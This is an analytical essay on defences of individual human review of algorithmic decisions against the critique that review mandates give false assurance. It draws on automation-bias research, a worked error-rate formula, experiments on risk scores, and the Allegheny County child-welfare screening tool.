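# Defenses of Individual Human Review Against the False-Assurance Critique

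## The false-assurance critique and what a defence of human review must answer

In individual human review, one person checks one decision or recommendation that an algorithm has made about somebody. In American criminal courts, for example, after the police arrest a man, a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk assessment program compares his details with those of past defendants, scores the chance of a new arrest, and recommends release. The judge reads the score, looks at the rest of the file, and then either follows the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an override.

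Here the review comes before the decision takes effect. It can also come afterwards, when a computer refuses someone's benefit claim and that person asks an official to look again. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the difference in causal terms. The judge is a "gate", because no decision is issued until she acts. The official is closer to a "switch", because the system decides by itself and the official can then redirect the result. Neither position is enough to make the review effective, they add, since the reviewer also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

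Many governments now have review mandates, which are legal or policy rules that make such review a condition for using algorithms to decide about people. These mandates are appealing because the agency gets the consistency of software and the person affected keeps the protection of human judgement. According to the false-assurance critique, however, reviewers seldom catch the software's mistakes, so the mandates make flawed algorithms look safe and protect nobody. Any defence of individual review must answer this critique. Ben Green, who works on algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has stated it most fully.

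### What review mandates require

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gathered 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern contested risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found them by searching recent legislation, academic work and news stories, not by random sampling, so they are better evidence of the forms that oversight mandates take than of how common each form is.

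Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that an agency or firm takes "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many countries outside Europe have imitated. Twelve of these laws and bills expressly let someone affected by an automated decision ask for a human to review it and consider changing it.

Another fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. All ten of the risk assessment documents also stress discretion. The developer of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, tells staff to use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses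 a tool to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home, answers critics by pointing to its supervisors' "full discretion" over which calls to investigate.

The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, a word meant to exclude officials who approve whatever the algorithm recommends. A Washington State law, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rest on facial recognition. Green draws three conditions from the seven as a group: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. None of the documents gives a standard for deciding whether a particular review is meaningful.

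### The argument

Green presents his case as two flaws, and the steps between them deserve to be set out one at a time.

1. A review mandate lets an agency use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions on the ground that a person will correct its errors, its biases and its rigidity.
2. People cannot reliably make those corrections.
3. So the algorithm's faults pass through to the people whom the agency decides about.
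4. Legislators, courts and the public nonetheless take the reviewer's presence as a reason to accept the algorithm, and ask less insistently whether the agency should use it at all.
5. When harm follows, agency leaders and vendors can point to the reviewer, who had the last word.
6. A mandate therefore gives false assurance, and governments should stop relying on it as the remedy for algorithmic harm.

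The inability to check is the first flaw. The cover that a mandate gives to agencies and vendors is the second.

Much of the support for the first flaw comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. It can lead a benefits officer to make an omission error, approving a suspicious claim because the software did not flag it, or a commission error, stopping an honest claim because the software flagged it, even though the documents contradict the flag. Researchers have found the bias in both experts and novices, and training reduces it but does not eliminate it.

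Green adds cases from the field. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to jail defendants whom the program would release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This racial gap is much harder to explain away than the extra detentions, which count as bad reviewing only if one already thinks them unjustified. A judge might say that she weighed something the score left out.

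The way agencies set up human review gives reason to expect these findings. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green made this point to the *Financial Times* in February 2025, according to a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025). He said that reviewers have many cases and little time, and that people who are poor at a prediction are unlikely to be good at evaluating one. This inference doesn't always hold, because a reviewer who predicts worse than the software on average may still notice that it has used the wrong person's record. But it explains why telling staff to be vigilant achieves so little.

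Green argues that each legal form fails in its own way. A ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the controversial systems, because courts and welfare agencies already have a human make the final decision, and an agency can avoid the ban elsewhere by adding a human in a token role. Review on request puts the burden on people who have already suffered the decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask. Discretion lets reviewers introduce their own errors. As for "meaningful" review, several experiments found that explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Green says the "vast majority" of the evidence, not all of it, supports his critique, and he cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

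### Cover for the agency, blame for the reviewer

Green's leading example of the second flaw is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The court knew of the doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use its scores if they exercised discretion and saw a written list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and that if they sometimes do, the due process concern the court had just dismissed returns. The court might have replied that a score can tip a close case without deciding it alone, but it did not uphold the sentence on that ground, and Green's dilemma is a real problem for the reasoning it gave.

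Agencies can use the reviewer in the same way outside court. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps sort job seekers, but when the public grew uneasy, it called the same algorithm only a "second opinion".

The clearest example of how blame is assigned after a failure comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had relied on it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Department leaders had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although such systems were known to have low accuracy on Black faces.

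Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, and the operators misread the instruments they had and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had put off repairs to a troublesome pipe, and the regulators who had ignored problems.

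Her cases concern reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars. Later writers extended her idea to reviewers of individual decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, applies it to a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug, where the blame goes to the nurse whose job has become catching the chatbot's errors. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing emergencies, goes further and includes rubber-stamp review in the definition of the idea. Its example is an operator blamed for approving a triage category that they had no means to check.

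*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law regulates such reviewers, holds that blame may be legitimate where the reviewer had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The charge of scapegoating therefore depends on how the agency has arranged the work, and a person's signature alone does not establish it.

The first flaw is supported by experiments and court data, but the evidence for the second is less direct. *Loomis*, Austria and Detroit document well what officials say when they want to justify or excuse an algorithm, but not what would have happened without a reviewer to point to. Detroit might have bought the same software and blamed somebody else. Green's claim that mandates cause agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have done without is plausible, but it is inferred from such statements.

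Green is also ambiguous about how the two flaws connect. He mostly presents the second as a consequence of the first, so that the reassurance is false because reviewers fail. Elsewhere he says that even a flawless reviewer would lend respectability to algorithms that violate rights or extend surveillance, and would draw attention away from the leaders who chose them. On this stronger version, better reviewing makes matters worse, because opponents lose their best argument against deployment. A defender who shows only that reviewers catch errors has therefore answered only the weaker version.

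### What the critics leave standing

Green does not want governments to give up algorithms, but he writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He would have people decide without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy and the decision calls for much discretion. When the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, he would rely mainly on it, and he warns that too much human involvement could lower the quality of the results. He would still hold reviewers responsible, but only for what anyone could reasonably expect of them.

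His alternative is institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing and give evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public or an elected body must approve the justification before the agency may use the algorithm.

Both sides can therefore want a judge to read the file. They disagree about whether her reading it is enough to make a doubtful algorithm acceptable, and about who must produce the evidence. Green assumes that review fails until an agency shows otherwise, while most mandates rest on the opposite assumption.

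Recent critics have kept the core of the position. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats Green's claims that these policies open a loophole and legitimise flawed systems, largely in his own words, and applies them to AI developers who offer a human in the loop as reassurance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a result that might have encouraged defenders of human review. In a field experiment in selective college admissions, reviewers' decisions did not shift systematically depending on which of two model scores they saw. The paper still cites Green and warns against treating this as an endorsement of human-in-the-loop arrangements. That caution is justified, because reviewers can be unswayed by an arbitrary choice of score and still miss errors.

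*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) restates the critique in a way that comes close to revising it. It uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the reality, and it argues that a recorded review may be poor evidence that an organisation could have stopped a harmful course of events. Yet its remedy includes substantial repairs to review itself: minimum time for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and measurable routes for overriding the system or escalating a concern. This is a less sweeping conclusion than the one Green draws from much the same diagnosis.

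### What the reviewer is there to do

Mandates for human review rarely specify what the reviewer is meant to achieve, which leaves unclear what would count as failure. Crootof and colleagues attribute this omission to a habit of thought they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that software handles context badly and people handle it well, and so adds a person without asking how the two will affect each other. To make the purpose explicit, they list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The right-hand column of the table adds what failure would mean in each role.

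| Role | What the person is there to do | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit the result to unusual circumstances, counter bias | Wrong outputs stand, or the reviewer spoils right ones |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Nobody can halt it in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | No reasons, or reasons invented afterwards |
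| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person, not an object | Nobody attends to the individual |
| Accountability | Answer legally or morally for the outcome | Blame falls on someone without control |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | Hard to identify, since presence is enough |
| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its spread | Decisions come as fast as before |
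| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | The job disappears |
| Interface | Help people to use the system or understand its results | People cannot get through to it |

One reviewer may fill several of these roles, and Crootof and colleagues point out that not all of them are meant to improve accuracy. The roles also require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who gives reasons needs insight into the decision but not necessarily the power to change it.

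The research behind the first flaw Green identifies bears mainly on the corrective roles in this list. Studies of automation bias, harmful overrides and misleading explanations test whether a person improves the machine's output, not whether a defendant received reasons or had someone listen to him. Green knows that lawmakers invoke dignity and human rights, but complains that they rarely offer evidence that review advances either. The complaint is fair, but a lack of evidence is a weaker objection than the evidence he has that review fails to correct errors. The second flaw applies more widely. It counts directly against the accountability role and almost exactly describes the stand-in role, which Crootof and colleagues suspect many humans in the loop currently play.

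The list does not justify every mandate. A reviewer who clears a case in seconds without opening the file gives no reasons and shows no respect, so rubber-stamping can defeat most of the other purposes too. There is also a danger that a defender will justify review as error correction until the data come in, then switch to dignity. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar move among professionals who want to protect their jobs but argue for them on grounds of accuracy. Anyone who defends review by appeal to a given role must explain what the reviewer has to do to fill it.

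### Four ways to reply

One step of Green's argument that a defender can challenge is the claim that people cannot make the corrections. Reviewers are useful if they remove more harm than they add, even if they are unreliable, and some results are better than the critique suggests. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), for example, untrained people caught about 80 per cent of a face recognition system's false matches in one setting, though performance varied with the algorithm and its configuration. Critics can answer that a mandate applies in every setting, while such successes depend on conditions that no mandate guarantees.

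A defender can also reject the premise that mandates exist only to correct outputs. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) accepts the findings on automation bias but argues that the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. If that is right, a reviewer may be valuable because she hears someone out, even where she seldom improves a prediction. This reply has the advantage of not disputing the experimental evidence. But the laws in Green's survey also promise protection from harm, and many people will see a hearing that never changes anything as another form of reassurance.

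Another reply is that repealing the review mandate may leave nothing in its place. Green wants institutional oversight instead, but a legislature could repeal the mandate without enacting the rest of his programme. If the likely result is an algorithm with neither a human reviewer nor public approval, a weak safeguard may be worth keeping. Green's own refusal to remove human oversight gives this argument some support. But the argument rests on a political prediction, which needs evidence of what agencies and firms do when a review requirement lapses. It also does not show that the safeguard works, and someone convinced by the second flaw Green identifies will say that a weak safeguard prevents the adoption of a stronger one.

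Finally, a defender can grant that reviewers perform badly but blame their working conditions, such as too many cases, too little information and no authority to disagree. Green treats the scope for improvement as an open empirical question, though he doubts that training and design could remove the flaws entirely. The reply is strongest where an agency can identify the problem and show that a change fixed it. It is weakest against Green's claim that some algorithms would be unjust even when accurate, since a better-equipped reviewer would only apply them more competently.

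## When a fallible reviewer lowers the error rate

A reviewer who misses most of a machine's errors can still reduce their number, provided that she seldom spoils the results it got right. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its yes/no outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that she corrects. Her false-override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes. The errors that remain after review are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced:

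error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils, that is, if e·c > (1 − e)·f. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 decisions.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | False-override rate (f) | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Right outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
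| 10% | 40% | 3% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 (8.7%) |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 8 | about 29 | about 41 (4.1%) |
| 85% | 20% | 30% | 850 | 170 | 45 | 725 (72.5%) |

The top two rows describe the same reviewer. She misses 60 per cent of errors, but she still lowers the error rate when the machine errs 10 per cent of the time. When the machine errs 2 per cent of the time, she doubles the number of errors, because in every 1,000 outputs she has 980 right ones to spoil and only 20 wrong ones to fix. She breaks even at a machine error rate of f/(c + f), or about 7 per cent.

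The reviewer in the bottom row is more likely to change a right output than a wrong one, but she still lowers the error rate because most of the machine's outputs are wrong. An agency that knew this could do far better by reversing every output. Error rates this high are unlikely across everyone an agency deals with, but they can arise among the people whom software flags, as with Detroit's face recognition. Michigan's unemployment agency also used software that wrongly accused many claimants of fraud. For a reviewer who sees only flags, e is the share of flags that are wrong, and she cannot correct cases the software failed to flag.

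Equivalently, review of a yes/no decision lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer is right in 40 of 67 overrides with the 10 per cent machine, but in only about one in five with the 2 per cent machine.

Suppose a reviewer ignores the machine's output and decides every case herself, with an error rate h that is the same whether the machine was right or wrong. Then c equals 1 − h, f equals h, and the error rate after review is h. She lowers the error rate only if she predicts better than the machine, and Green doubts that she does. A reviewer who predicts less well than the machine has to leave most outputs alone to lower the error rate, overriding one only for a particular reason, such as the machine having used the wrong person's record.

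### Unequal costs, and what the formula leaves out

Counting errors treats them all alike, which few people would accept for bail or welfare. Take 1,000 recommendations to stop somebody's benefit, and let A be the harm of a wrongful stop and B the harm of an undue payment. Review is worthwhile if e·c·A is greater than (1 − e)·f·B. If 20 of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer from the top two rows prevents 8 wrongful stops and lets about 29 undue payments continue. She roughly doubles the number of errors but still does more good than harm if a wrongful stop is more than about 3.7 times as bad as an undue payment.

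Depending on the weight given to each kind of error, her review can also do more harm than good. If the 1,000 recommendations are to release defendants, she prevents 8 releases that would have gone badly and jails about 29 people who would have caused no trouble. If she reviews recommendations both to stop payments and to make them, the agency has to calculate the effect of each separately and add the results, because she may catch wrongful stops and wrongful payments at different rates.

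Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare but very serious errors, even where a machine is more accurate on average. The argument is sound, but it depends on people catching those errors, and an average accuracy score cannot show whether they do.

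The formula also leaves out expense and delay. With the 10 per cent machine, an agency pays for 1,000 reviews and gets 13 fewer errors, or about 77 reviews for each error removed. Everyone waits longer, including the 900 people whose result was already right. A defendant whom the program would release may spend another night in jail waiting for the review.

The formula treats c and f as fixed traits of the reviewer, but she sees the machine's advice while forming her judgement, and it may change what she thinks in ways that are hard to quantify. An agency therefore cannot work out her catch rate from how well she decided cases before the software arrived. The formula also assumes that she acts once, at the end. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements: trivial monitoring, in which a person can only stop the process; endpoint action,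 in which the machine hands over the work and the person finishes it; and involved interaction, in which the two pass the work back and forth. The formula fits a reviewer who accepts or reverses a finished output, but in involved interaction the person may have shaped the output before it can be counted as right or wrong.

### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence on whether people improve a machine's results is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments resemble review before a decision takes effect. To compare tasks scored differently, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g,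 the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

Humans and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Critics of human review usually cite the second comparison. It differs slightly from the one that matters for a review mandate, which is whether a person improves on the machine, because in some experiments the human was the better performer. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. When the human was better alone, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46.

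Two tasks from one study in the meta-analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, more than either achieved alone.

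These averages set limits on c and f but are not enough to calculate them. For the bird pictures, the error rate fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent, so participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. For the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. They may well have corrected many mistakes and introduced even more. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

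The results varied greatly across experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, which they often studied on platforms they had built. The comparison with people alone also showed signs of publication bias, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. The less favorable comparison showed no such signs.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), finds the same pattern in generative AI. Software agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have made mistakes. They also excluded simple predictive models,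 the kind behind many risk scores, so the analysis is more relevant to people working with chatbots than to judges and benefits officers. Like its predecessor, it pools overall performance and does not separate correct overrides from false ones.

Green's own early experiments come closer to the courtroom. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a pretrial risk score from court data and tested it in June 2018 on 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. Only some participants saw the score, and more accurate forecasts were paid more. Among defendants who did not violate the terms of release, participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7 per cent as more likely than not to do so. Participants with the score wrongly rated 14.8 per cent,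 and the score alone wrongly rated 10.1 per cent.

The score also forecast more accurately overall than the participants who saw it, so leniency alone does not explain its lower false positive rate. Only 23.7 per cent of those participants did better than the score over their 25 cases. The participants most confident in their own forecasts tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. They rated the risk higher than the score did for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones.

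Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tried to improve people's predictions by changing how they received the advice. In March 2019 they assigned 1,156 participants to pretrial cases and 732 to loan applications, and divided each group among six conditions. A control condition gave no advice. In the others, participants saw a plain score, a score already filled in as the default answer, a score with an explanation, or a score followed by the true outcome, or they made their own forecast first and revised it after seeing the score. Every kind of advice except the score followed by the true outcome improved on no advice, and forecasting first worked best. But no condition led people to rely on the score more when it was performing well and less when it was performing badly. This is a serious problem for the defence, because a weak predictor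 needs that selective reliance to be a useful reviewer.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and their design put human reviewers at a disadvantage in one respect. The participants were not judges, and apart from race and gender, the defendant profiles they saw contained only the five facts that the score already used. They could not read a police report or question the defendant. The experiments therefore show that people are bad at reworking a statistical forecast from the same data, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone reading the case file would notice that the data were wrong.

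The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used professionals instead. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They trained models on the results, then asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Some staff had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

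The warning made no visible difference, as participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. They somewhat favoured women without advice, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model, which also shifted their choices against Italian applicants. Review did not stop the discrimination, although participants did not follow the models blindly. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

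Critics of human review mostly worry about automation bias, which keeps c low. The professionals also had the opposite problem of overriding the model too often. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking its advice, which suggests that many of their overrides were mistakes by the standard they were paid on. The 55 per cent figure is not itself a measure of c or f, but a reviewer who reversed 45 per cent of a machine's outputs at random would raise an error rate of 10 per cent to 46 per cent.

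The experiment also raises a question about what should count as an error. In tests on the applicants' data, the generic model for lending was 91.7 per cent accurate and the fair one 84.5 per cent, though the researchers caution that these figures may be too high because they had no separate test data. If the gap is real, a participant who overrode the generic model to treat women fairly would have made more errors by the measure that determined their pay, but perhaps fewer by the standards of discrimination law. Participants who followed biased advice may have been reviewing badly or doing what they were paid to do. In later interviews with 13 participants, they spoke of representing their employer's interests and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

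The Centre concluded in its public summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The evidence supports the first claim for this task. The second is less clear because the experiment had no condition in which the generic model chose by itself, and the staff may have reduced the effect of its bias even while adopting some of it.

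Other experiments suggest that such influence is common. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press report in HCAMag, describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices mirrored the bias. Because four of the candidates were equally qualified, no choice among those four was a mistake on the merits, so the experiment is a clean test of influence but a poor measure of how often reviewers catch errors. GovTech reports that in a later experiment by Green and Chen, risk scores made participants' decisions more unequal by race, and participants did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted. Reviewers who absorb a machine's bias in this way have no reason to override its recommendations.

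### How often are the machines wrong?

A given reviewer helps when e is above her break-even point and harms when it is below, so much of the dispute is about how high e is. Critics can expect it to be low if agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, and the meta-analysis found that adding a person lowers performance in that situation. On this view, review mandates apply mostly where they do harm.

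Defenders can answer critics with the critics' own evidence. Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately than public servants, but he also writes that tools in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare have had notably high error rates. Both can be true, because an algorithm can predict better than people and still be wrong very often. Green and Chen's second experiment illustrates this. About 32 per cent of its defendants violated the terms of release. On the researchers' accuracy scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 1, the algorithm scored 0.803 and participants averaged 0.768 across all conditions. By the same formula, someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, only slightly below the algorithm.

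The critics' premise therefore doesn't establish that the software's error rate, e, is low. If staff err 40 per cent of the time and the software errs 30 per cent of the time, a reviewer still has many mistakes to find. But the premise does make review harder to defend. The reviewer in this example cannot rely on her general judgement, which is worse than the machine's, and her catch rate must be more than 2.3 times her false-override rate. The face recognition experiment found high catch rates, but the experiments with risk scores offer little evidence that people achieve them when they have the same few facts as the machine.

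Appealing to a high e is also awkward for a defender, because a worse machine leaves more for a reviewer to correct but gives an agency less reason to use it. In the bottom row of the table, review removes 125 errors per 1,000 decisions and leaves 725. An agency could truthfully report that its reviewers had improved the system, and the public would still be wrong to feel reassured. The formula compares a reviewed machine with the same machine unreviewed, whereas Green would often compare the reviewed machine with staff who decide without it. The finding that people do better with AI than alone gives some support for using the algorithm rather than staff alone, but it holds only on average and mostly in tasks much simpler than a custody decision.

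The defenders' point is strongest when nobody knows the software's error rate. Suppose an agency thinks its new software probably errs 2 per cent of the time, but might have a fault that makes it err half the time. The reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of correct outputs adds about 2 percentage points to the error rate if the software is sound. If it is faulty, she cuts the rate from 50 per cent to 31.5. Hiring her lowers the expected number of errors as long as the chance of a fault is greater than about one in ten. This argument for review as insurance doesn't require her to be good at her job, but it does assume that she performs equally well in both situations. She might become more alert after seeing many strange results, but Green and Chen's participants could not tell when a score was performing badly, so an agency should not count on it.

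Insurance of this kind is most useful before anyone has tested the software, and agencies should reconsider the case for it once someone has. An agency could learn a lot by checking how many of a sample of overrides were right. For some decisions this is straightforward, since an official can establish from the documents whether a claimant was entitled to the money. It is much harder for bail, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have come back for trial. Green and Chen could score forecasts only for defendants whom courts had released, for this reason. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release, the kind of override that most worries critics, the court usually cannot tell whether she was right.

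## Machine errors that reviewers caught, and those they missed

Measuring what share of machine errors reviewers catch in a working agency requires knowing, from a source other than the reviewers, which outputs were wrong. Agencies rarely know this. Allegheny County gained this knowledge by accident when the software behind its child-welfare hotline showed staff the wrong risk scores.

### The broken score in Allegheny County

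People call the hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. She can use the caller's account and the county's records, which include hundreds of items on the family's earlier welfare cases, criminal history and other dealings with the authorities.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The tool converts each estimate into a score and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it adds the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen the report out, but only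 with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, some database queries returned zeros in place of real figures, so the models used incomplete family histories. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, because workers had no choice to make in those cases. That left 11,802 reports.

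Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply following the screen. Where the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the reports whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

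Reviewers also resisted some scores that were too high, screening in 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory but only 57 per cent of those mislabelled as mandatory.

The investigations that followed give these choices some support. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But this measure excludes every family the workers screened out, and the staff who decided on services may have been responding to the same history that the call workers read.

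### Noticing an error and deciding independently

The workers still gave the tool's score some weight. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They also kept using the call and the records, which still contained the correct family history.

Nothing in the data suggests that the workers knew the scores were faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not. A worker who reads a troubling file and sends an investigator may never ask why the score was only 12. Whether the worker spotted a malfunction or just trusted the file makes no difference to the child, but it matters a great deal to the agency, because a reviewer who corrects single cases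 without recognising a fault will not report it, and the software will keep producing wrong scores.

The workers were also less selective than they appear from the headline figures. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels, but if mistakes were uncommon, they also overrode nearly a third of the correct ones. If a tenth of the labels were mistaken, then in every 1,000 labelled reports the workers overrode 43 mistaken labels and about 297 correct ones. In that case, their review raised the error rate, measured against the tool's intended score.

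However, that is a poor standard, because "correct" here means only that the software showed the number it was built to show, and that number takes no account of the call. A worker may be right to screen out a high-scoring family if the complaint is trivial or an investigator visited last month. The study therefore shows that workers responded to facts the tool had lost, but it cannot show how many of their decisions were right.

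The study has other limits that affect how far its findings generalise. Except at the top of the scale, workers showed no comparable tendency to correct scores that were too high. They were better at noticing when the tool had underrated the risk to a child than when it had overrated a family's risk, though review mandates are usually meant to protect the overrated families. The study is also retrospective, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working arrangements to find out what had helped. The workers had also learned to read the records before the tool existed, and someone hired later, who has never screened a call without a score, may not do as well.

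### The tool alone and the tool with workers

The same county also supplied evidence on race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated all the calculations. The table gives the new figures, which cover reports where workers had a choice.

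| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The hypothetical tool screens in every child it rates as high risk, which would mean investigating 58 per cent of all the children. Investigating more children of every race could explain some of the wider racial gap, but the gap is also wider in relative terms. The tool alone would have screened in Black children at 1.36 times the white rate, compared with 1.16 times for workers using it.

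This is good evidence that following the score without the workers would have changed who faced investigation. It is weaker evidence that the workers corrected the tool. Their decisions differ little from those workers made before the tool arrived, so they may mostly have carried on as before. A smaller racial gap also does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because the number of mistakes depends on how many of the children were in danger.

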